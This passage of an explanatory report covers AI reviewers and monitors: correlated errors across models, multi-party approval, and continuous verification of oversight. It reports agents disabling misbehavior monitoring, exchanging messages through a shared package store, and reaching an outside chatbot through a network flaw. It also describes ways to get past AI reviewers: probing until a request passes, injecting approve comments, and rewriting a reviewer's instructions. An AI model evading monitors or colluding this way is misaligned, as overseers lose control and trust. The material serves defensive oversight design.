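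The simplest remedy is for the program to report every day, even when it finds no problems, so that a missing report is a signal. But a program can report on schedule while reading the wrong file. To catch this, somebody can weaken a setting on a test project each week and confirm that the alarm reaches the right person.

A second checker helps if it fails for different reasons. NTNU's *Shock model*, teaching material from a Norwegian university, gives a formula for groups of components that includes a share β of failures that hit them all at once. For two checkers, either of which is enough, both are down for about this share of the time:

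(λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

If each of two checkers fails once every two years and people inspect both every quarter, unrelated failures leave the control without a working checker for about 2 days a year. If one failure in ten affects both checkers, perhaps because they use the same login, the total is more than 4 days a year.

Barnett and colleagues checked their AWS analysis tool against the software that grants access and against a program they wrote from the public documentation. The tool and the access software agreed in all of the roughly 1,500 test cases, but the documentation was wrong or incomplete in two unusual situations, and AWS corrected it. They did not retest how Zelkova interprets individual policies, because it had already been heavily used and tested for years.

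Every chain of checks ends at a part that people trust because of its record or because it is simple enough to inspect. COSO ranks reviewers from least to most objective, starting with people reviewing their own work, then colleagues, supervisors and finally people with no stake in the control. It also suggests quality reviews of the internal audit department, and warns managers not to reduce their own monitoring just because an outside auditor found nothing wrong.

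An extra layer is worth adding if it is simpler than the one below it and fails for different reasons. A person who expects an alarm every Friday and knows whom to call when it doesn't arrive meets both requirements with very little effort. When that person is on holiday, somebody else has to watch for the alarm.

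## AI systems as reviewers and monitors

Organizations now use AI models for some of the checking that people used to do. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), models grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the scores that other models learn from, and monitor deployed systems. They also review code. In any of these jobs, a second model adds protection only if it catches the first one's mistakes.

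### Where AI oversight needs two parties

Programming agents are the most familiar case. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the outage involving Kiro, and GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward a project's required approvals. The reviewer of an agent's change may therefore be a person, a different model, or the same model that wrote it.

Another natural use for multi-party approval, often called joint authorization in this setting, is controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring, and the developer can't recall a copy, so there is a good case for requiring two people to approve an export.

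Coverage is the hardest condition to meet for weights. Training jobs write new copies, backups store them, and the servers that answer users read them all day, so two people can't approve every read. A company could let approved programs read the weights freely and require two people to approve any change to those programs or any transfer of a copy elsewhere. An engineer who can change the server software without a second person's approval could still bypass the rule, even if every recorded export listed two approvers.

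The EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), an organization may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed start date for the rules on this class of high-risk system. Even then, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border agencies are probably among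 the main users of these systems, so the waiver could exempt much of their use.

The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. The word "separately" suggests that each should make their own comparison, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. Both may also compare the same pair of photographs, so a close lookalike could fool them both.

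An AI reviewer can't be either of the two, because the article requires natural persons. Organizations that write their own approval rules have to decide for themselves whether an AI reviewer can count as an approver.

### Whether an AI reviewer is a second party

If an engineer can edit an AI reviewer's instructions, choose its model or discard its verdict, the engineer can produce its approval alone, so the two are one party. The reviewer can be a separate party if another team controls all three and the engineer can't change them.

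A dishonest engineer can get past an AI reviewer without an accomplice by finding a request that the reviewer misjudges. If the reviewer runs on a model that anyone can use, the engineer can privately test versions of the request until one passes. This is much harder to do with a human colleague, who may remember the earlier attempts and report them.

Repeated submissions are a simpler form of the same problem. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one approval. The real figure is probably lower because a model tends to repeat its verdicts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in repeated answers from one model. An organization can prevent resubmission by making a refusal stand until a person clears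 it.

With separate control and binding refusals, error independence is the main remaining doubt.

### A panel of nine models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, a task in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer generations have since replaced most of them.

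The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-votes formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 judges with uncorrelated errors. A majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel's majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Kohli calculated that if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. A manager who sees nine approvals might reasonably expect a much lower error rate.

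The obvious remedies did little. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Weighting votes by accuracy barely helped either. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Ten human answers drawn at random for each item were worth about 5.8 votes, although this comparison favours people because the human majority also defined the correct answer.

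It is less clear how far the result applies to an approval rule. Kohli repeated the test on a task where judges choose the better of two responses, and again found about two effective votes. That task is still a choice between fixed options, and Kohli cautions that code review may differ. Newer models' mistakes may also be more alike, or less alike, than those of these nine models.

A majority vote is also a poor model of a rule under which any refusal blocks the request. Suppose each question in Kohli's main test were a harmful request, and each wrong answer a failure to refuse it. The best judge alone would have let through 28.2 percent of the requests. All nine judges, each with a veto, would have let through only 5.1 percent, less than a fifth as many.

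Letting a single refusal block a request would cause many false alarms. All nine judges were right on only 290 of the 1,000 items. If they made mistakes just as often on harmless requests, 71 percent of those requests would be wrongly refused by at least one judge. Staff would soon demand a weaker rule, such as requiring several refusals to block a request, which would provide less protection.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

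Two studies from 2025 covered far more models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people answering independently would probably exceed the chance rate too.

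Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought the two as independent reviewers would have gained almost nothing from the second on those questions.

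In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, among 130 models, that the more capable ones shared more of their mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and adjusted for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Both studies predate today's models, so the trend may have changed. If it has continued, the most capable reviewers now on sale are also the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

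Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. The nine judges marked written answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67 percent of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

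The usual answer to this problem is to choose a reviewer from another model family, and Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps. They took pairs from 15 open-weight models and had the two models in each pair judge the same claims separately. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, rather than from the models' written answers. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

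The formula for two reviewers shows why the benefit was so small. If each reviewer accepts 20 percent of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each reviewer's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. A less accurate reviewer from another family can therefore be worse than a more accurate one from the same family.

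False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across the model pairs and datasets that Gorbett and colleagues tested. A one-point difference between family averages is tiny by comparison, so an organization would learn much more by testing the two models it plans to use.

### When every model fails at once

Chen proved that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models fail together, so measuring every pair is not enough if the rule uses three or more reviewers.

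A few requests that get past every model can produce this gap. Suppose 1 percent of harmful requests get past all models, and each model misses 9 percent of the rest at random. Two models would then both miss about 1.8 percent of harmful requests, and three would all miss about 1.1 percent. A hundred models would still all miss 1 percent. A few extra models catch nearly all the random misses, and after that, more models add cost and false alarms but no protection.

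Chen looked for this effect in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than any of Kohli's judges. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent, but even the low end is above the prediction. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five.

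Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions twice, first with answer options and then without. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero to ten when the options were removed. Searching a program for a flaw that nobody has listed is probably closer to answering without options, so multiple-choice studies may understate how often a whole panel misses something.

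These tests measured how well models solve problems, and checking a solution can be easier than producing one. However, no one is trying to deceive a model when it takes a mathematics test.

Scores alone also can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each give a proposed change 8 out of 10. They would give the same scores if the change deserved an 8, or if it deserved a 5 and all three overrated it by three points. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved that this holds in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Disagreement between judges reveals their individual errors, but finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a test result or a flaw whose location someone already knows.

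The shared error matters more when an AI author writes many versions and submits the one that the judges like best, because this also selects for versions they overrate. If the judges' average score has no constant bias and its errors have no unusually heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating of the chosen version is at most

√(2v · ln K)

where K is the number of versions and v limits the variance of the panel's average error. With ten versions, the limit is about 2.1 times √v, and with a thousand it is about 3.7 times. More judges reduce v, but only down to the part of the error that they all share.

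Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "40 is less than 50" and "40 is more than 50". If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

### Measuring a reviewer against its author

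Most of these studies compare models doing the same job. An organization that uses one model to write code and another to review it needs to know whether the reviewer is unusually bad at catching that particular author's mistakes. Ghanem calls the measure of this the coincident-failure ratio:

ratio = share of the author's changes that are flawed and pass review ÷ (share that are flawed × reviewer's miss rate on independently planted flaws)

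The denominator is the share of flawed changes that would pass if the reviewer treated the author's changes like anyone else's.

Suppose 10 percent of the author's changes contain a flaw, and the reviewer misses 30 percent of those flaws but 12 percent of independently planted ones. Flawed changes that pass review then make up 3 percent of all changes. If the author's and reviewer's errors were independent, the figure would be 1.2 percent, so the ratio is 2.5. The share of flawed changes cancels out, so dividing 30 by 12 gives the same answer.

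With 200 flaws of each kind, the reviewer has missed 60 of the author's and 24 of the planted ones. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

2.5 × exp(±1.96 · √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/24 − 1/200))

or about 1.6 to 3.8. The organization can be fairly sure that the reviewer has a particular weakness for this author's flaws, but not how large it is. With only 50 flaws of each kind, the interval would run from 1.1 to 5.9, which is almost too wide to be useful.

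About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 24 missed planted flaws. Planting 600 flaws instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about 1.8 to 3.4, if the miss rate stayed the same. Planted flaws are also easier to obtain than the author's own flaws. Somebody has to find the author's flaws that the reviewer missed, through an expert audit, a different tool or later bug reports. Flaws that none of these methods find are not counted, so the true ratio may be higher.

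The ratio can also be too high. Officers at the European airport found planted images easier to catch than real items, and planted flaws in code may also be easier to catch than natural ones. The reviewer would then miss more of the author's flaws than of the planted ones, even if the two models had nothing in common.

A crossed test can distinguish flaws that are hard to find from flaws a model misses because it has the same blind spot when writing and reviewing code. Two models each write code, and each reviews both sets. If both reviewers miss 30 percent of the flaws in the first model's code, those flaws are probably hard to find. If each misses 30 percent of the flaws in its own code and only 15 percent of those in the other model's, a shared blind spot is much more likely.

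Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a reviewer might be independent of an author on memory errors but not on permission errors. This multiplies the number of flaws required. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements, and nobody had yet tested directly whether models that write, defend and attack the same software share their failures. The closest evidence is about writing code. The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents found many shared failures. Another study that Ghanem cites combined five programs from different models by majority vote, and reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

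### When a model update changes the ratio

The ratio describes a pair of models, so replacing either one can change it, even if the reviewer's account name and instructions and the number of required approvals stay the same.

Suppose a supplier updates the model behind an AI reviewer. The new version is better overall, but its developer trained it on much of the same material as the model that writes the code.

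| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws missed | 12% | 8% |
| Author's own flaws missed | 12% | 24% |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 1 | 3 |
| Flawed changes that pass, if 10% of changes are flawed | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The supplier could truthfully report that the reviewer now misses a third fewer flaws in its standard test, even though twice as many flawed changes would get through for this customer. A daily comparison of settings would find no difference, and the approval log would look normal.

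According to Ghanem, a model writes flawed code because the code looks normal to it, and a reviewer trained on the same examples is likely to find it normal too. This can happen even if different companies sell the two models, because both may have learned from the same public code or from the outputs of the same older model.

An update to the author model can change the ratio just as easily, and the team that runs the reviewer may not hear about it. A higher ratio doesn't always mean that more flawed changes get through. Suppose a new author model introduces flaws in only 2 percent of its changes, but the flaws are subtle and the reviewer misses half of them. If the reviewer still misses 12 percent of planted flaws, the ratio rises from 1 to about 4.2. But only 1 percent of all changes are now flawed and pass review, slightly less than the original 1.2 percent. An organization therefore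 needs both the ratio, which shows how much the reviewer's independence contributes, and the share of all changes that are flawed and pass review, which shows how much harm gets through. Ghanem advises measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes.

### What AI reviewers do well

AI reviewers have no close equivalent to many of the human weaknesses described earlier. They don't get bored after hundreds of harmless requests, hesitate to contradict a senior colleague or rush because a shift is ending. They can also read every change, at any hour.

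The first verdict is also much easier to hide from an AI reviewer than from a human one. The Sydney nurses almost never managed an independent check, but software can leave the first verdict out of an AI reviewer's input every time. Software can also hide a model's verdict from a human reviewer until they have recorded their own. Ghanem treats this order as a condition of useful human review, since someone who reads the model's answer first may adopt its assumptions.

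AI systems can also find flaws that people have missed. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which the competing systems worked without human help. The systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. Each task cost about $152 on average, which makes it practical to check code that would otherwise get no review.

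Combining models from different families improves accuracy when the models are about equally good. Chen found that a vote among three such models was more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best single model in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen combined models without matching their quality, majority votes on a hard test were on average ten points less accurate than the best member alone, because weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Letting any single reviewer refuse avoids that problem, though a weak reviewer will still cause more false alarms.

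Giving reviewers different evidence can also make their errors less alike. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that at equal safety, a payment-approval rule that counted distinct sources of evidence blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent.

Deterministic tools, which apply fixed rules, are often a better second check than another model. A type checker rejects code that uses data in a forbidden way, and a fuzzer feeds a program strange inputs to see whether it crashes. These tools don't learn what normal code looks like from examples, so they don't share a model's blind spots for the flaws they cover. Ghanem prefers them to AI reviewers wherever a suitable one exists. Some are as simple as comparing totals, which would have exposed Citibank's mistake with the Revlon loan.

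These tools leave much unchecked. A fuzzer finds crashes but can miss a program that sends customer records to the wrong person without crashing. Even a mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification permits the harm, every tool and model may correctly report that the program meets it. Ghanem therefore leaves it to people to decide what the program should do.

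For a routine, easily reversed code change, an AI reviewer from another model family and deterministic tests may well protect better than a tired colleague. The case for relying on them is much weaker when exporting a model's weights, because a mistake is permanent and a dishonest insider may have practiced getting past the AI reviewer. For these exports, a company would do better to keep both human approvals and also let the AI reviewer block the export.

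## Continuous verification of AI oversight

Continuous verification means testing whether the conditions a control depends on still hold, for as long as the control is in use. It is needed because these conditions can lapse unnoticed. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened during training to a condition for overseeing its models.

### Training runs that graded a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intent. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to leave those signs out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt so that training can favour the better ones. If the grader also sees the reasoning and marks the model down for mentioning a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers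 who want to monitor reasoning therefore try to keep it away from the graders.

OpenAI accidentally let graders read the chain of thought (CoT) of several recent models during part of their training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw a draft of OpenAI's disclosure, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

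OpenAI found the lapse after building a program to detect this kind of grading and applying it to past training runs. Redwood gives no start or end date for the lapse. It affected the training of at least two models, and OpenAI had released affected models by the time it disclosed the problem.

OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can judge a model from its reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training, so the usual measurements gave no warning. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. This is good evidence against a large effect, and Redwood wrote that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80 percent of the concern the news had raised.

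Redwood's remaining worry was about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those, the penalty would apply to about 15 attempts per million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). This would hardly change an average score, but frontier training runs are so large that it might still teach a model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the models had learned to suppress concerning statements.

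Before a training run starts, a program can check whether any grader can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI apparently had a rule against this long before it had an automated check.

### Turning independence into statements that can fail

In this hypothetical example, an AI developer releases software only after three approvals. An engineer prepares each release with a coding agent and approves it, an AI reviewer reads it, and a release manager makes the final decision. A separate team maintains the AI reviewer. The developer's numbers are also invented, and its verification scheme is a proposal, although real organizations already use parts of it.

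Testing the claim "our approvers are independent" requires specifying what result would disprove it. The developer therefore starts by replacing the claim with five narrower statements.

| Condition | Statement | Test | Closest existing practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of releases | Every version in use has all three approvals | Compare running versions with approvals every night, and try to release a harmless package with one approval missing | Google checks running programs against its policy at least daily |
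| Coverage of monitoring | Every job in which a model uses tools reports to a monitor that can stop it | Compare all jobs with the monitor's list every night | OpenAI connects its research jobs to a central stop system |
| Separateness | No two people can produce all three approvals | Recompute the smallest controlling group after every change in authority | AWS uses software to list who can reach certain data |
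| Examination | The release manager misses fewer than 20 percent of planted flaws | Plant a flawed release every two weeks on average | Airports plant images of weapons in X-ray scans |
| Error independence | The AI reviewer misses the coding agent's flaws at most 1.5 times as often as other flaws | Measure again when either one changes | Proposal only, from Ghanem |

Suppose an engineer turns off the AI reviewer's approval requirement for a migration on Monday and forgets to turn it back on. That night the test package goes through with only two approvals, so the developer knows by Tuesday morning that the requirement is still off.

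The developer should set the limits according to how much harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it makes 500 releases a year and 2 percent of them, or ten, contain a serious flaw. If the AI reviewer misses 20 percent of the flawed releases, two reach the release manager. If the manager also misses 20 percent of those, one flawed release gets out about every two and a half years, compared with two every year if the manager stops reading.

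Every test result also needs an expiry date. After that date the statement counts as untested, and the developer treats untested statements as failed. Otherwise, if a test program crashed, the dashboard would keep showing its last passing result.

### Mapping authority through agents

To test separateness, the developer needs a map of everyone who can produce or influence each approval. Surapani and colleagues sort the parties behind an AI agent's action into five layers: the person who wants something done, the organization that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they call. A sub-agent may have its own credentials, memory and hidden instructions, so a map that stops at the main agent can leave out a lot of authority. Delegations can also branch and merge, which an organization chart can't show.

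Suppose the coding agent starts a sub-agent to update documentation. The sub-agent has a key to a shared folder, which also contains the AI reviewer's instructions. The engineer can now have the sub-agent rewrite those instructions so that the reviewer approves a bad release. The smallest controlling group falls from three people to two, the engineer and the release manager.

If an administrator granted the key, the program recomputes the map and finds the problem within minutes. If the sub-agent came across the key while working, there is no grant to trigger the recalculation. The developer would then find out the next morning, but only if it compares each night's tool calls with the map and the sub-agent has used the key. An unused key that nobody recorded could stay hidden much longer.

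The text that the AI reviewer reads can also influence it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent has permission to read but which may contain a stranger's instructions. The reviewer has the same weakness because it reads the engineer's code comments. Changing permissions can't solve this, since the reviewer has to read the release. To test the reviewer, the developer can plant comments telling it to approve and check that it ignores them.

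Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody intended. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a July incident at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages by writing files to an internal store of software packages. The map should therefore link any two agents if one can write where the other can read.

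Some administrators can act as any of the approvers. The person who runs the login system can reset all three approvers' passwords, so the smallest group that can control approvals is one person. Requiring two administrators for each reset raises that to two, still short of the three that the separateness statement implies. The developer could also require consent from someone outside the company, or record the shortfall as an accepted risk. It should also have different people administer the approval system and the system that stores test results. If one cloud company hosts both systems, the map should include that company too.

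### Jobs that nobody monitors

A monitor can work perfectly on the activity it covers while missing a whole class of activity it doesn't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier RL runs and had not covered all inference (running a trained model) and training that used tools. OpenAI then required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability, and for every use with tools of its upcoming Astra model. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, monitoring covered all internal use of tools.

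Customers who build agents on OpenAI's models have different coverage depending on how their programs send requests, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*.

| Type of request | Monitored | Stopped automatically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses API, with a supported way of carrying context between requests | Yes | Can be |
| Responses API, without one | Yes | No, although customers can receive alerts |
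| Chat Completions API | No, although other safety checks apply | No |

If the imagined developer's coding agent used an OpenAI model, an ordinary software update could remove the agent from monitoring. Suppose an engineer switches the agent to Chat Completions for compatibility with an older program. The agent works as before, and the only visible change is that alerts stop, which could be mistaken for a lack of problems. The nightly comparison would reveal the gap by the next morning if it started from billing usage records, which include the unmonitored requests.

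OpenAI checks requests in the table's first row while the agent is working, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor flags it. An alert can mean that the system has registered a block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The imagined developer also runs a harmless job every week, triggers the alarm on purpose and checks that the job ends.

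Agents can weaken monitoring themselves, as *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported in October. The developer should therefore deny its agents access to the monitor's settings and have a separate program test those settings.

### A new reviewer under the old name

Whenever the author or reviewer model changes, the developer has to measure the coincident-failure ratio again to see whether the reviewer still catches this author's flaws as well as it catches other flaws. Ghanem lists prompts, search sources and other tools among the things that can lead two models to make the same errors, so the developer should also repeat the measurement when the AI reviewer's instructions change.

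A supplier may update a model without telling anyone. To catch this, the developer gives the AI reviewer the same 50 old releases every night. If its verdicts normally change on two of them, nine changes would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and the developer should treat it as a new reviewer. This test would miss an update that didn't change those 50 verdicts, so the developer should also measure the ratio on a fixed schedule.

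Finding enough of the author's own flaws takes longer. At ten flawed releases a year, collecting 200 would take 20 years. The developer can collect them much faster by having the coding agent repeat 2,000 old programming tasks for which the developer has hidden tests. If 10 percent of the results fail, this produces 200 flaws in a day or two. The resulting ratio applies only to flaws that the hidden tests can detect, so people still need to look for other kinds.

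Small changes in presentation can also distort the measurement. Ghanem cites a study in which renaming parts of a program reversed GPT-4's answer on whether the code was vulnerable in about one case in six, and adding unrelated functions reversed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is an old model, but testing each flaw in several versions of the code is an easy precaution.

Suppose the supplier updates the AI reviewer on Monday. The fixed set exposes the change on Tuesday morning, and the developer has a new ratio by Thursday. Until then, the AI reviewer can still block a release, but its approval doesn't count, and another engineer has to review each release. Someone also rereads any releases that went out on Monday.

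### Planted releases

OpenAI tested a rebuilt monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity. Such replays are a sensible minimum, but they may overstate how well safeguards work, because engineers usually build new safeguards with past incidents in mind.

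The imagined developer's security team would plant flawed releases without warning. It would take a real release and put back a flaw that the company has since fixed, choosing flaws that the AI reviewer is known to miss because the release manager has to catch those. If the manager approved a planted release, the release tool would match it against a sealed list and block it. The list can only block releases, so nobody could use it to get a flawed one sent out.

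If releases with planted flaws arrive at random, about once every two weeks, a manager who has stopped reading will approve one after an average of two weeks. The chance of it taking more than six weeks is about 5 percent. At ten releases a week, around 20 could go out unread before the developer noticed. When a manager misses a planted flaw, someone therefore rereads every release since the manager last caught one.

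One miss doesn't show that the manager has stopped reading. If the manager misses none or one of the 26 releases planted in a year, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the manager misses fewer than 20 percent. With two misses, the true rate could plausibly be above 20 percent. To show a rate below 5 percent, the developer would need about 60 tests without a miss, which would take more than two years at this pace.

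Managers or AI reviewers may learn to recognize the tests. If they spot a share r of the planted releases and always refuse those, but miss a share m of the others, the measured miss rate is

(1 − r) × m

If approvers recognize half the planted tests and catch all of those, a true miss rate of 20 percent will be measured as only 10 percent. To estimate the share of tests that approvers recognize, the developer can mix planted releases with real ones and ask people and models outside the approval process to pick out the planted ones. If these outside reviewers do much better than chance, the tests need more work.

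A measure can also lose its value when people have a reason to improve it. If the manager's bonus depends on catching planted flaws, the manager can earn it by refusing anything doubtful, so the developer also has to count refusals of good releases. If the team that maintains the AI reviewer trains it on the planted flaws, its score will rise even if it gets no better at finding other flaws. The security team should keep the planted flaws secret from both the manager and the maintenance team, and retire each one after use. OpenAI's grading mistake carried a similar risk, because rewarding a signal in training can make it less reliable.

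### Evidence that survives the people it concerns

The people whose work a test checks shouldn't be able to change its result. In the proposed scheme, the test program signs a record of the statement, the versions it tested, the time and the result. The engineers, the release manager and the AI reviewer's team cannot access the signing key. The record then goes into a store that accepts additions but no changes or deletions.

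An administrator could alter records in that store, so each record also includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a record's contents, so changing an old record would break its match with the hash stored in the next one. Every evening the store sends the latest hash to an outside auditor. If an administrator deleted Monday's failed test on Wednesday and rebuilt the rest of the chain, a check that evening would show that the new chain didn't match the hash the auditor received on Monday.

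Records of an agent's actions need more detail. Surapani and colleagues list the chain of parties behind a tool call, the operation, its target and arguments, the authority delegated for it, the time, and the source of the information behind it. A customer can't rely on a supplier to keep all this. OpenAI warns that its alerts don't provide a complete audit history, and an alert might not include a reason.

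Detailed records may contain private data and give an intruder more to steal, but deleting them quickly can prevent later checks. OpenAI could scan past training runs for graded reasoning only because it still had enough information about them. A developer could, for example, keep full records for a year and only the signed results after that.

A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the test was sound. The developer should therefore still create a harmless fault every week and confirm that the test fails.

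### What stops when a test fails

After a failed test, people with a release waiting will be tempted to explain the failure away. The developer should therefore decide the consequences of a failure before a release depends on the result.

| Failure | What stops | What restarts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A version in use lacks an approval | That version and all new releases | Full approval, and a fix to the route it took |
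| A job doesn't report to the monitor | That job | A successful stop test |
| Two people can produce all three approvals | Releases without a further approval from someone outside that pair | Removal of the extra authority |
| The release manager misses one planted flaw | Nothing, but a colleague rereads recent approvals | Not needed |
| The release manager misses two in a row | The manager's sole authority, so a deputy must also approve | Five planted flaws caught in a row |
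| The AI reviewer's ratio is too high or unknown | Its approvals stop counting, but its refusals still block | A new measurement within the limit |
| A test result is a day late | Whatever would stop if the test had failed | A fresh result |

An emergency override would still be available, with the usual review afterwards. Otherwise a broken test could block an urgent security fix.

OpenAI already has parts of such a system. Under the procedure it announced in August, the most serious alerts go immediately to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the output if it fails, which should make a failure obvious.

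On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. If this alert fell under the August procedure, the teams took far longer than the 30 minutes it allowed. The slow part was the human decision, so a faster stop button wouldn't have helped. OpenAI now stops the work automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

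False alarms do more harm when they trigger automatic stops. Suppose the developer checks 400 jobs every night, and each check gives a false alarm once in 200 nights. The developer would get two false alarms a night, or 730 a year, compared with perhaps four real lapses. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A slower second program that filtered out 95 percent of the false alarms would leave about 36 a year, and roughly one alarm in ten would then be real. But the second program may also filter out some real alarms, so the developer should include it in the weekly test.

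OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to control costs. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful and expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is a lot of money for a large developer, but human review would cost far more. If agents took 100,000 actions a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, a developer would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, who would probably start approving actions by habit.

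The imagined developer therefore lets agents carry out reversible actions while the monitor checks them. Agents have to wait for the monitor's result before taking irreversible actions, such as publishing a model's weights.

### Safety cases that can lapse

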